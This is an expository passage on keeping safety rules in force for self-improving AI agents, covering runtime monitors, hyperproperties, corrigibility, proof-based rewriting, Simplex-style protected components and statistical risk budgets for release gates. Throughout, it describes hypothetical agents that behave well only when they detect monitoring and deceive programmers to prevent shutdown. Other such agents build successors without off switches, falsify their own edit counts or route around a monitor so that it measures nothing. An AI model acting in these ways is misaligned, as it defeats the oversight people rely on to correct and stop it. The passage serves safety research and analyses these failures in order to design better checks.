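The difficult part of a rule on network access is defining what counts as access. Schneider describes a monitor for a similar rule, that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states. The first permits sending. When the program reads a file, the monitor moves to the second, in which it ends the run at any attempt to send. But there may be many ways to send a message, some deep in the system, and whoever writes the rule has to find them all. For example, an agent with no network connection of its own might save a file that another program uploads every night.

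Ray's version of the spending rule caps how much an agent can send to any one recipient in a day. Before each transfer, the gate checks that the new total for that recipient would not exceed the cap. If the cap is $100 and the agent has already sent $80, the gate allows a transfer of $20 and blocks one of $30. The agent could still send $100 to each of ten recipients, because the cap applies to each separately. The check also works only if the cost is known in advance. If an agent rents computers by the hour, the bill may keep rising after the monitor has halted the agent, just as the clock keeps running in Schneider's example.

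The rule "Never assert what you believe to be false" has the form of a safety property, since a lie occurs at a definite point and later truthfulness doesn't undo it. But a monitor that reads only an agent's messages can't observe what the agent believes. A false report that "all tests passed" may be a lie in one run and an honest mistake in another, and the two runs may leave identical records. If they do, more computing power would not help the monitor tell them apart.

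A common substitute is a judge, often another AI model, that estimates from the messages whether the agent is being deceptive. Ray analyses such judges using the example of deciding whether an email contains personal data. The information available to a judge sets a lowest possible false-alarm rate for each miss rate, and combining judges that use the same information cannot lower it. The measured error rates may also not hold in a working gate. When the gate blocks an action, the agent may try something else, and its new proposals may be harder to judge than those in the logs used to measure the rates.

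### Rules that compare several runs

Suppose an agent asks permission before deleting files whenever it detects a monitor, and otherwise deletes them without asking. Its behaviour will look exemplary in every run where it detects a monitor. To find the fault, someone would have to compare runs with and without signs of observation.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) developed a general theory of such rules. An ordinary property is a set of traces, so each run can be checked against it separately. A *hyperproperty* is a set of sets of traces, and checking it requires looking at the whole collection of runs that a system can produce. For example, a rule may require the mean response time over all runs to be below one second. A single slow run doesn't break this rule if the others are fast enough.

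Their main example is *noninterference*, which requires that commands from users with access to secrets have no effect on what ordinary users observe. For every run, there must be another run without the secret commands in which ordinary users observe the same things. The requirement that an agent "would act the same if unobserved" has the same form, with signs of observation in place of the secret commands and the agent's actions in place of what ordinary users observe. A run is acceptable only if a matching run exists, and no single trace contains that information.

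A tester who can run the system more than once can detect more. If the agent is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always lead to the same actions, the tester can prove a breach by finding two runs that differ only in the signs of observation but in which the agent acts differently. Clarkson and Schneider call a rule *k-safety* if every breach can be shown with at most *k* runs. They prove that such a rule can be checked by treating *k* copies of the system as one larger system, in which the rule becomes an ordinary safety property. For *k* = 2, two copies run side by side, and a monitor reports a breach when their actions differ.

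Language models usually generate text partly at random, so two runs may differ for reasons unrelated to observation. The rule can then require only that, for every run with signs of observation, a matching run without them is possible. Clarkson and Schneider show that no finite collection of runs can refute a rule of this form, because the missing match could still appear in a later run. Testers can compare how often the agent does something with and without the signs, which gives statistical evidence but no proof. They also need recorded runs in which the agent detects no sign of a test, since models may behave differently when they detect one.

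A stricter rule may help here. Schneider points out that monitors meant to prevent information leaks enforce a stronger condition, which implies that there are no leaks. Similarly, an operator could bar an agent from every file and process that would reveal whether a monitor is running. A monitor can enforce this rule, but the rule guarantees that the agent behaves the same with or without a monitor only if the operator has thought of every revealing sign.

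Hyperproperties are also easier to lose. If a modification removes some of a system's possible behaviours and adds none, the new version keeps every safety property of the old one, but it may lose a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, so its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A new version that always outputs the secret bit only does what the old one could already do, but it now reveals the secret.

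### Predicting harm from a program's code

A gate could try to avoid the limits of observation by examining a modification's code to work out in advance what it will do. A theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 restricts how far this can go. It applies to any property of what programs do, rather than how they are written, that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

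The proof builds on a 1936 result by the mathematician Alan Turing, who showed that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt. Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program ever sends an email. For any program *T* and input *I*, we could write a new program that first runs *T* on *I*, without access to email, and then sends one email. The new program sends an email if and only if *T* halts on *I*. The checker could therefore be used to decide whether any program halts on any input, which Turing showed is impossible, so no such checker can exist. The same construction works for other behaviours. If a program that runs for ever and does nothing already has the property being checked, the proof uses the opposite property.

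Rice's theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text. Anyone can check the 500-line rule exactly by counting the lines that differ between two versions. But the rule is a poor guide to harm because it concerns the program's text and not what the program does.

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) apply the argument to harm. They imagine a function, Harm, that determines whether running a given program on a given input would harm people. A controller disables the program if it would. They replace the email with a routine called HarmHumans. The combined program harms people exactly when *T* halts, so no procedure can compute Harm for every program. They then assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world, and conclude that no procedure can solve the containment problem, which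 is to stop such a machine whenever it would harm people and let it act otherwise.

The mathematics is sound, but it shows only that no single procedure can be right about every program. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge made this point in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Likewise, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and ends is entirely predictable. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which argues that people can't contain powerful AI, notes that the proof applies only to the general case of arbitrary programs.

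Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection. They accept that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that a machine under such restrictions could not help with problems like epidemics and poverty. CSER replies that a system could outperform people at every task they routinely face without running arbitrary subroutines. This reply is weaker for self-improving systems, because a coding agent spends much of its time running code it has just written.

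A time limit works better in that case. An operator can find out whether a program halts within a million steps by running it for a million steps. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine worked under time limits, so nobody had to determine whether their code would ever finish. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that a procedure may exist for solving a similar problem for programs of any given size, although its complexity has to grow without bound as the programs get larger.

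The proof also leaves out what is usually the hardest part, predicting whether a program's effects will hurt anyone. HarmHumans does harm by definition, so the only question is whether the program reaches it. An engineer reading a real modification can often tell that the code will finish but not whether it will do harm. CSER accepts that the consequences of complex programs may be very hard to predict in practice, and Rice's theorem has little bearing on that difficulty.

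A gate can also work within the theorem by rejecting every program that it can't prove safe. If its method of proof is sound, its only errors are false alarms. Schneider describes one such arrangement, *proof-carrying code*, in which the supplier attaches a proof that the program obeys a rule, and a checker verifies the proof before the program runs. The checker can be simple because the supplier has to find the proof. The gate will reject any safe modification that nobody has proved safe, which for a large program could be most of them. The proof also shows only that the program obeys the written rule.

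Monitoring avoids the limit set by Rice's theorem because it doesn't require predicting what a program will do. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a rule that a program may never write to the boot sector, the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts. In their model, the boot sector is storage cells 0 to 511. No procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever write there, but a monitor only has to compare the address of each attempted write with that range.

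### What the checkable rules leave out

A monitor can therefore enforce a rule that forbids a listed action or caps a running total, if it can observe and stop the action in time. "Never switch off the command log" is such a rule, and it would have caught the one-line change that the 500-line rule missed. But the monitor won't stop harm that comes from an action nobody thought to list, or from a combination of permitted actions.

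Rules can cover combinations that people foresee. According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the defences that come with today's agents are mostly rules, and developers must write new rules about sequences of steps for each application. The study tests a general language for such rules, metric first-order temporal logic, which can express conditions on order, timing and data. For instance, a rule might block payments to any account number that first appeared in an email within the past hour. Such rules can separate harmful runs from harmless ones more precisely, but they depend on the contents of the trace. An attacker may be able to write into the trace, and so may a self-modifying agent that keeps its own logs.

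*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, rates monitoring during a run as the best combination of practicality and demonstrated safety improvement, but monitoring's guarantees cover only the next step or a short stretch ahead. The survey adds that blocking unsafe actions doesn't ensure that a task ends safely, which is a liveness problem. If a monitor halts an agent halfway through moving a customer database, the agent may have broken no rule, but the customers' records may be split between two systems.

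*ProbGuard* (2025) describes a monitor that estimates the probability that a run will stay safe from its current state. It intervenes before a breach, when that probability falls below a threshold the user has chosen. It was tested on self-driving vehicles and household agents. Early intervention would leave more time for a stop to take effect, and time is short when a system is improving fast. But the estimate's accuracy depends on the monitor's model of how the agent behaves, which can become out of date when the agent is modified.

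## Keeping a rule in force when the system rewrites itself

The theory of monitors assumes that a program can't alter its monitor, but a system that rewrites itself may be able to. A rule can then fail in two ways. The system may delete it, as when a program removes the improvements counter because it looks like a bug. Or the rule may remain while the system changes so much that the monitor no longer measures what its designers intended. Locking the rule against deletion doesn't prevent the second failure.

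An unprotected instruction may survive many rewrites, but only by luck. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Roesner and Kohno gave hyperagents contaminated practice tasks involving security certificates that no outside authority had vouched for. The meta agent responded by adding a standing instruction to skip the certificate check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks. A safety rule in the same editable text would be no better protected, and it would be more likely to be lost if obeying it lowered the system's score.

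Designers can instead put the rule in the system's aims, in a proof that the system must find before each rewrite, or in a separate component that the system can't write to.

### A rule among the system's aims

In 2008, Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system would protect its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future versions pursue them too. If so, people could make a rule last by making it one of the system's goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues expressed the argument mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) and found that it holds only for agents that evaluate their future in a particular way.

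In one version of their model, the agent chooses two things at each step, an ordinary action and the utility function it will have from then on. A utility function gives every situation a score between 0 and 1. The agent works out the value of a choice *a* as

*Q*(*a*) = E[*u* + *γV*]

where E means the expected value, *u* is the score after the next step and *V* is the value of everything later. The number *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes later scores count for less. The formula leaves two details open. The score *u* may come from the agent's present utility function or from the one it is about to adopt, and *V* may or may not allow for the fact that a changed agent will act differently. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways of settling them:

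- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future situation with whatever utility function it will have by then.
- An *ignorant* agent uses its present function, but predicts the future as if changing itself would not affect what it does later.
- A *realistic* agent uses its present function and predicts how its changed self will act.

One example is a program that earns rewards for legal chess moves and wins. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. If the discount factor *γ* is 0.9, a hedonistic agent values the replacement at 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the highest value any future can have. It makes the change and then has no reason to play well. In the worst case, its only remaining goal is to stay switched on and keep receiving its score, and people may find it hard to stop.

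An ignorant agent assigns the same value to changing its scoring function as to keeping it, so it may change the function by accident. Designers who assume that an agent's actions can't affect the agent itself will typically build this type. A realistic agent predicts that the changed program would play badly. Its current function gives bad play a low score, so it keeps that function.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if any realistic agent starts with the best possible policy, every policy it later gives itself will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as ones that save computing time, and nobody has to add a penalty for self-modification.

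A rule in a realistic agent's utility function would therefore survive self-modification if, as the proof assumes, the agent understood the consequences of its changes. But the proof doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the information the function receives. The chess program might alter the board software to report wins. Likewise, an agent with a limit on edits might keep the limit but falsify the count of its edits.

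The same stability protects a mistaken rule. If engineers wrote a limit of 500 into the utility function and later decided it should have been 50, a realistic agent would resist the correction. The theorem is also limited to ideal agents with an explicit utility function. Today's language models have no such function to inspect, so nobody can look up whether a model values a rule in the way the proof requires.

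### Why a successor may lack the off switch

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, looked for aims that would make an agent *corrigible*, meaning that it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off. In their simple model, the agent acts once, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. Its utility function should make it shut down if they press the button and pursue its normal goal if they don't, and should give it no incentive to cause or prevent the press. The agent should also build only successors that obey the button.

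Even the two requirements about the press are hard to meet together. Suppose the agent expects 100 points from its normal goal if nobody presses the button, and the chance of a press is 50%. At a cost of five points to that goal, it can deceive the programmers and reduce the chance to 10%, or alarm them and raise it to 90%. Its best choice depends on how many points it gets for shutting down:

| Points for shutting down | Expected points if it does neither | If it prevents the press | If it provokes the press |
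|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 87.5 | 27.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 99.5 |
| 200 | 150 | 105.5 | 189.5 |

At 20 points the agent deceives the programmers to stay on, while at 200 it alarms them, perhaps by deliberately doing harm, so that they will turn it off. Goldstein considers this a major challenge for an AI whose goal is to be shut down, but argues that it is not so serious.

At 100 points, shutting down is worth as much to the agent as carrying on, so it has no reason to interfere. But the value of carrying on generally depends on what the agent has already done. A technique by Stuart Armstrong, one of Soares's co-authors, therefore adjusts the compensation after each action to keep the agent indifferent between the two outcomes.

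This indifference removes the agent's reason to give its successor an off switch. Suppose it can build a successor that obeys the button, worth 99 points because the shutdown code takes some effort, or one without the code, worth 100. If somebody presses the button, the compensation makes up the difference between shutting down and carrying on, including any loss because the successor ignores the button. The agent therefore expects 99 points from the first successor and 100 from the second however likely a press is, so it builds the second, which people can't turn off.

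Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the aim of this research as a switch that the AI wants to preserve even when it can modify itself. Indifference does not make the AI want to preserve the switch. Soares and colleagues did not find a utility function that met all their requirements.

They also considered and rejected a penalty for building agents without shutdown buttons. The agent would still benefit from escaping control, so it would have a reason to search for a workaround that the definition of a new agent didn't cover. It might, for instance, start a background process that does the same work as a new agent. They argue that designers should not build a system that carries out this search, even if the designers expect the search to fail.

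### A proof before every rewrite

The Gödel machine takes the second approach, since it has to prove that a change will help before making it. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gives it two parts. One acts in the world and collects rewards. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the program's own initial code and its utility function. The search produces pairs, each made up of a proposed rewrite and a proof. The program carries out the rewrite only if the proof establishes that

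utility of rewriting now > utility of leaving the program as it is

If the program is left as it is, the search continues, so the proof also shows that the rewrite is better than waiting for another one. The proof covers later rewrites too, since they are part of the new version's future. The program doesn't have to calculate either utility exactly. It may be easy to prove, for example, that doubling the speed of a frequently used subroutine is worth the moment it takes to install the faster one.

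The Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its software, including the proof searcher. It can even replace its utility function, provided the new one is provably better according to the old one. Deleting the proof searcher would mean that nothing required a proof any more, and Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine might do this, for instance if the highest reward came from repeating one simple action forever as fast as possible.

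This arrangement does not protect a behavioural rule that is outside the utility function. Suppose an agent has to stop for review after 50 edits, but its utility function counts only completed tasks. Stopping takes time away from tasks, so the agent may well be able to prove that removing the stop is useful, and it would then remove it. To protect the rule, the designers would have to include it in the utility function, which brings back the difficulties with aims.

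Like any gate that demands a proof, a Gödel machine also rejects good changes, either because no proof exists or because it runs out of time or memory before finding one. Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* that current methods for improving a harness rely on test results instead, but we can infer less about later versions from a test than from a proof. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found a mismatch between a coding agent's benchmark score and its potential for further self-improvement.

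### The Löbian obstacle

An agent has difficulty proving that it can rely on a successor that reasons exactly as it does, even with unlimited time for proofs. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and named it after the mathematician Martin Löb. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls an agent *tiling* if it creates successors similar to itself, which create further successors.

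Let *T* be a formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and write □φ for "*T* proves φ". It seems reasonable that *T* should be able to prove □φ → φ, which means that if *T* proves a statement then the statement is true. Löb's theorem severely restricts this:

if *T* proves □φ → φ, then *T* proves φ

So *T* can vouch for its own proofs of a statement only if it can already prove the statement itself. The argument uses a sentence that refers to its own provability:

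1. Construct a sentence *L* that is equivalent to □*L* → φ, or "if *T* proves *L*, then φ".
2. If *T* proves *L*, it can also prove that it does so, and the two together give φ. *T* can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □*L* → □φ.
3. Suppose *T* also proves □φ → φ. Combined with step 2, this gives □*L* → φ.
4. But □*L* → φ is equivalent to *L*, so *T* has now proved *L*. It can therefore prove □*L* and, from step 3, φ.

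If *T* could prove □φ → φ for every statement, it could prove every statement, including 1 = 2.

Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved in *T* that the action is safe. Before creating a faster successor that follows the same rule, it must prove that everything the successor does will be safe. The agent can prove that if the successor does an action *b*, then *T* proves "*b* is safe". To conclude that *b* is safe, it must also prove □(*b* is safe) → *b* is safe. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for actions that it can already prove safe.

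The successor may be safe, and its proofs are as reliable as the agent's own, but the agent can't show this in general by its own standard of proof. It could avoid the problem by working out in advance every action the successor might take and proving each one safe, but the purpose of building a better successor is that it will find things the agent couldn't.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered partial solutions, one of which is to give each successor a weaker formal system. An agent that starts with *T* plus the assumption that everything *T* proves is true can approve a successor that uses *T* alone. Ten layers of such assumptions allow ten generations, but each generation can prove less than the one before. Adding infinitely many layers doesn't help, because any descending chain of these systems still ends after a finite number of steps.

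Another solution uses an endless series of systems in which each relies on the next. This normally leads to a contradiction, because the first system can transfer its own proofs to the second and so prove its own consistency. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff blocked the transfer by making each step conditional on the number *n* not encoding a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory. The first system can check this for any particular *n* but can't prove it for all of them. An agent using this series would never run out of systems, but it would reach the strange conclusion that set theory contains a contradiction.

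In a third version, the agent reasons with an unknown number *k*. If a successor proves an action safe for *k* further steps, the agent concludes that it is safe for *k* − 1. Seen from outside, *k* can be arbitrarily large, so the chain of successors can be arbitrarily long, but it is unclear what *k* would mean to the agent. These results show that the obstacle is not absolute, but they don't provide a design that anyone could build. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) still lists agents' reasoning about themselves among the open problems.

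The obstacle matters most when the agent replaces the procedure that accepts proofs. A fixed checker outside the agent, as in proof-carrying code, avoids the need to prove that future proofs in general can be trusted. People can decide for themselves whether to trust *T*, but they give up any improvements the agent might make to the checker.

### A component the system can't write to

Control engineers have long used a fixed part to supervise a changing one. Crenshaw (2008) traces the *Simplex architecture* to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. A Simplex system has a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can verify completely, and a second controller that performs less well but is simple enough to verify. A decision module, which must also be simple, lets the complex controller run as long as the simple one could still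 take over safely. Similarly, the Boeing 777 has a sophisticated new flight controller, with an older design based on the 747's as its backup.

Suppose a cart moves towards a wall at up to 10 metres per second, and its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second. It then needs 10 metres to stop. If the decision module checks ten times a second, the cart can travel another metre between checks, so the module switches to the simple controller, which just brakes, when the wall is 11 metres away. The module only has to check whether the cart could still stop after a command. This check doesn't depend on why the complex controller chose the command, so engineers can rewrite that controller as often as they like, and the controller could also rewrite itself.

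For a self-improving agent, the monitor and gate serve as the decision module, and the simple controller might be a program that suspends the agent or restores an approved version. The Infinity Machine's kernel is a protected part of this kind. Wei and colleagues include the separation in their definition of a self-improving harness, which lets a proposed version change its internal checks but not the final assessment or the records behind it.

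The comparison is weakest in how the system decides when to switch. An engineer can use the laws of motion to calculate exactly how much room the cart needs, but nobody has an equation for the last moment at which people could still undo what an agent has done with an email account and a company's source code. The separation between the agent and the monitor also has to hold in practice, because an agent without permission to write to the monitor could still change it by persuading an engineer to install an update it suggests.

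### Letting the system tighten its own limits

A completely fixed rule can't benefit from what the system learns. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes a compromise in which the system can tighten its rules on its own but needs human approval to loosen them. Soni built this arrangement into Antahkarana, a program that runs AI agents and controls what they can do.

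When an agent proposes an action, a scoring program rates how novel and risky the action is. A component called the control ring then allows the action, notifies someone or blocks it. For an allowed action, the ring issues a single-use token that is valid only for that action, and the tools that affect the outside world work only with a valid token.

The system can propose changes to its policy, but only in a restricted language that covers thresholds and blocked categories of action. The language has no terms for the programs that judge proposals, so a proposal can't alter them. Each proposal then goes through a fixed series of checks:

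- A mechanical comparison of the old and new policies determines whether the change is a tightening or a loosening. The system's own description of the change doesn't count.
- The checks run the new policy against a collection of attacks and against records of earlier cases.
- They compare the predicted effect with the measured one, and close the proposal if the two don't match.
- A tightening that passes can take effect automatically. A loosening waits for a person.

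In Soni's demonstration, the system used evidence from near misses to propose lowering the risk score at which it notifies someone from 0.80 to 0.59. An action with a score of 0.70 would previously have gone ahead without a notification, but now triggers one. Because the change tightened the rule, the system adopted it once it had passed the checks. Moving the cutoff back to 0.80 would require human approval.

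Soni checked the rule that no action may bypass the ring against a small model of the system and found no violation in any of its 291 reachable states. Soni also broke the model in three ways to show that the checking program could detect faults, and it found each one within eight steps. Over six further releases, the core safety rules stayed the same while the test suite grew from 122 tests to 563.

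A later release applied the arrangement to changes in ability as well as policy. The system proposed new strategies for a small AI model, whose accuracy on unseen questions rose from 20% to 70%. The gate rejected one proposed strategy that only made the model more confident and another that made it less accurate.

This is good evidence that the basic mechanism works as designed, at least in the model, but much weaker evidence about how it would handle a capable system trying to get around the rule. Soni acknowledges that the exhaustive check covers only a small model and that all the results come from the project's own tests. The policy demonstration also involved only one change.

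The one-way rule is also likely to make false alarms more frequent, because without human intervention the cutoff can only fall. A stricter rule is not always safer. For example, if sending a warning to an engineer counts as a category of action, blocking those warnings would count as tightening the rule.

Soni's proof does not cover the learned program that scores the risks. If a later version of this program gives 0.50 to the action that used to score 0.70, the action will go ahead without a notification, even though the cutoff is still 0.59 and nobody has approved loosening it.

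### When a rule no longer measures anything

The cart can lose its protection in the same way, without any change to its decision module. If its brakes wear until they slow it by only 4 metres per second every second, it needs 12.5 metres to stop. The module will still switch at 11 metres, as its designers intended, but that distance was right for the unworn brakes, so the cart will hit the wall.

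A self-improving system can change such facts much more thoroughly. Suppose a rule requires a program with 1,000 heuristics, like the one Yudkowsky imagined, to stop after 50 unreviewed edits to them. The program can't write to the component that contains the monitor and the limit. It usually makes 20 edits a day, and an engineer reviews them each evening.

One day the program trains a neural network to imitate its heuristics' decisions. The network is faster, so the program changes one line elsewhere in its code to send every decision to the network instead. It leaves the heuristics files untouched, and the monitor correctly reports no edits that day. From then on the program retrains the network every night, changing millions of weights. The monitor still reports zero edits, so the rule will never stop the program again, even though the program has followed it perfectly.

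To repair the rule, someone has to decide what now counts as an edit. If every adjustment of the weights counts, the program will reach the limit within seconds of training, but if only a whole training run counts, the program can change its behaviour completely 50 times before a review. The engineer could instead give the old and new versions the same 10,000 test cases and count the decisions that differ. This may be closer to what the designers cared about, but it is a new rule that needs its own limit, and the old limit of 50 is little help in choosing one.

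The engineer also has to notice that the rule needs repair. A lower limit on the count would help. If the program normally makes 20 edits a day, a week without any should trigger a review, just as exceeding the upper limit would. The lower limit would fail if the program kept making small edits to heuristics it no longer used. A gate could also keep a list of the parts each rule depends on and hold any modification that removes or stops using one of them. In the example, the gate would have to recognise that the one-line change took the heuristics out of use.

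Such changes can be hard to recognise because they may be far from the part they affect. Wei and colleagues point out that a change to shared context, scheduling or error recovery can alter the inputs to unchanged components. For instance, a monitor that reads a log depends on the component that selects what is logged. Pu and colleagues add that when a system revises its evaluation criteria, a higher score may reflect a change in what the score measures. They conclude that people need to reassess the evaluations and safeguards whenever the mechanism of improvement changes.

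### Rules stated in outside quantities

A rule lasts longer if it refers to something that doesn't depend on how the system works inside. A program that replaces its heuristics with a neural network still uses computing power, spends money and changes files, and the operator can measure all three without knowing about the replacement.

| What the rule limits | What the operator needs to measure it | What can change while the reading stays the same |
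|---|---|---|
| Edits to heuristics | Heuristics that the system still uses | Almost everything, once the system stops using them |
| Files changed | A record from the file system | How much of the system's behaviour each file controls |
| Computing power | A meter on the machines | How much the system achieves with each hour |
| Money spent | Access to the accounts | What the money buys |

A limit on processor time can become too loose when an agent rewrites itself to be more efficient, even if the meter stays accurate. Suppose an agent may use 100 processor-hours a night, and a later version needs only 10 for work that used to take 100. The same limit now allows ten times as much work. The operator could lower it to 10 processor-hours to keep the amount of work constant, but would first have to find out how much more efficient the agent had become. The meter also does not count any work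 that the agent moves to somebody else's computers.

Engineers can also infer very little from outside quantities about what the system is trying to do. A $40 bill, for example, could come from an agent running its tests or from one copying itself to a rented computer. If engineers instead find that an agent has edited a heuristic for asking permission before it deletes anything, they know what to investigate. But the rules that are most informative about a system's aims tend to refer to its internal parts, which the system can replace.

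An operator can schedule reviews of the internal rules using a quantity measured outside the agent, such as processor time. The agent might have to stop after every 1,000 processor-hours, even if it has broken no other rule. At each stop, an engineer would check that the heuristics, logs and scores named in the other rules still exist and still affect what the agent does. The engineer would also have to reconsider the interval if the agent became more efficient, because an agent ten times as efficient could change ten times as much between checks.

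## How errors and small changes add up over many modifications

A rule that stays in force and measures the right thing can still fail over many modifications. A self-improving system may propose thousands of them, so a gate that rarely errs on any one may still pass a harmful one eventually. A monitor can also measure every modification accurately and miss a change that builds up in steps that are each too small to exceed the limit.

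### How misses accumulate

Suppose a gate wrongly passes one harmful modification in a thousand. If its errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through in *N* harmful proposals is

1 − 0.999^*N*

If a gate has a one in 1,000 chance of passing each harmful proposal, independently of the others, the chance that it passes at least one is 9.5% over 100 proposals, 63% over 1,000 and more than 99% over 5,000. To keep that chance below 5% over 1,000 harmful proposals, the gate could pass only about one in 20,000.

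A small test can't establish such a low rate. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) calculates that to show a miss rate of at most 5%, a gate must reject failures on about 59 separate tasks without a miss. By the same arithmetic, showing a rate of at most one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tasks, and one in 20,000 takes about 60,000. The tasks have to be separate because a gate tends to repeat its mistakes. One judge in the study made four misses, all on the same task. The upper bound on its miss rate was 20% when calculated from runs and 37% when calculated from tasks.

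Limiting the error rate of each decision doesn't limit the total number of errors. The gate in *PACE* (2026) caps the chance of accepting any one change that isn't a real improvement. If the cap is 5% and an agent proposes 200 useless changes, the gate could accept as many as ten of them on average.

In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) instead divide a fixed error allowance among all the tests a system will ever face. They replace the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test that a change raises a chosen score. If the total allowance is 5%, test number *k* may have an error rate of 0.05/(*k*(*k* + 1)), which is 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.045% for the tenth. These rates never add up to more than 5%, so the chance of ever accepting a change that fails to raise the score is at most 5%. This guarantee requires valid tests and an evaluation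 that the system can't alter.

The drawback is that later improvements need stronger evidence. In one calculation, a test with at most 512 observations detected a small real improvement 28.7% of the time at an error rate of 5%, but only 4.6% of the time at the stricter rate used for the tenth test.

Wu and colleagues also simulated 2,000 runs in which a program adjusted a method of numerical integration over 40 rounds. When the program adopted every change that looked better in a quick trial, it accepted at least one bad change in 76.5% of runs. With the shared allowance it accepted none, but it needed 8.9 times as many evaluations. A separate 5% test for each change also let no bad changes through and needed fewer evaluations than the shared allowance did, so this experiment is better evidence for careful testing than for the shared allowance.

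### Bounded risk and continued improvement

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a gate can keep its total risk bounded for ever while it goes on accepting useful changes. Let *h*ₙ be the chance that the gate passes the modification at step *n* if it is harmful, and *g*ₙ the chance that it passes the modification if it is safe. Scrivens sets two conditions:

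*h*₁ + *h*₂ + *h*₃ + … is finite

*g*₁ + *g*₂ + *g*₃ + … is infinite

The condition on *h* means that, on average, only a finite number of harmful changes get through, however long the system runs. A constant miss rate, such as 0.001, violates this condition because the total grows without limit. The condition on *g* rules out a gate that becomes so strict that improvement eventually stops.

The conditions conflict when safe and harmful modifications can look alike. Suppose the gate judges each modification by a set of features *x*, and every combination of features found among safe modifications also occurs among harmful ones. Let *L*(*x*) be how many times more common the features *x* are among safe modifications than among harmful ones. If *A* is the set of features that the gate accepts and *P* is the distribution of harmful modifications, then

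*g* = ∫ *L* d*P*, taken over *A*

Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on the integral of a product, separates this into a factor that depends on *L* and a factor that depends on the miss rate. For any number *α* above 1,

*g* ≤ (∫ *L*^*α* d*P*)^(1/*α*) × *h*^(1 − 1/*α*)

The integral on the right covers all possible features, so its value is the same for every gate. Writing *C* for that factor and *β* for 1 − 1/*α* gives

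*g* ≤ *C* *h*^*β*

As the gate's miss rate approaches zero, its acceptance rate for good changes, *g*ₙ, must therefore approach zero too. Suppose the miss rate falls as *c*/*n*^*p*, with *p* above 1 so that the total risk is finite. Then *g*ₙ is at most *C* *c*^*β* / *n*^(*pβ*). A large enough *α* brings *β* close enough to 1 that *pβ* is above 1. If *C* is still finite at that *α*, the values of *g*ₙ have a finite sum, and the gate fails the condition on *g*.

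For example, suppose the miss rate is 0.01/*n*², and the features of safe and harmful modifications follow bell curves whose averages are one standard deviation apart. With *α* = 3, *β* is 2/3 and *C* is about 2.72, so the bounds on *g* add up to about 0.45. Even if the system proposed a safe modification at every step forever, the gate would accept, on average, fewer than one in total.

The proof does not cover risk that falls very slowly, such as 1/(*n*(ln *n*)²) from the second step onwards. These risks have a finite sum, but raising each one to the power *β* makes the sum infinite, so the bound no longer rules out endless improvement. Scrivens accepts that the best possible gate may then meet both conditions.

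### What a finite risk budget allows

No real system makes infinitely many modifications, so Scrivens also calculates the most that a gate can accept in *N* steps. Suppose the gate gives each modification a score. Harmful modifications average 0 and safe ones average 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. A randomly chosen safe modification then outscores a randomly chosen harmful one 76% of the time. If *B* is the total risk budget, meaning the sum of the miss rates, the best policy is to divide it equally between the steps. With a safe proposal at every step, the largest average number of acceptances is

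*N* × Φ(Φ⁻¹(*B*/*N*) + 1)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

With a budget of 0.1 over 1,000 steps, the gate may pass at most one in 10,000 harmful modifications. It therefore has to reject every score below 3.72. Only 0.33% of safe modifications score higher, so it passes about three out of 1,000. With a budget of 1 over a million steps, it passes about 87 out of a million safe modifications. Even that budget isn't especially safe, because if every proposal were harmful, the chance of passing at least one would again be 63%.

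The result depends heavily on the separation between the two averages. With a budget of 0.1 over 1,000 steps, a separation of 2 raises the number from three to 43, and a separation of 4 raises it to 611. If the overlap comes from random error in independent tests, running four times as many tests doubles the separation. Wu and colleagues similarly prove that the expected number of acceptances stays finite when the evidence from each test is bounded, and note that this limit may not apply to a gate that can gather more evidence. However, extra tests won't expose a harmful modification that passes all of them for the same reason.

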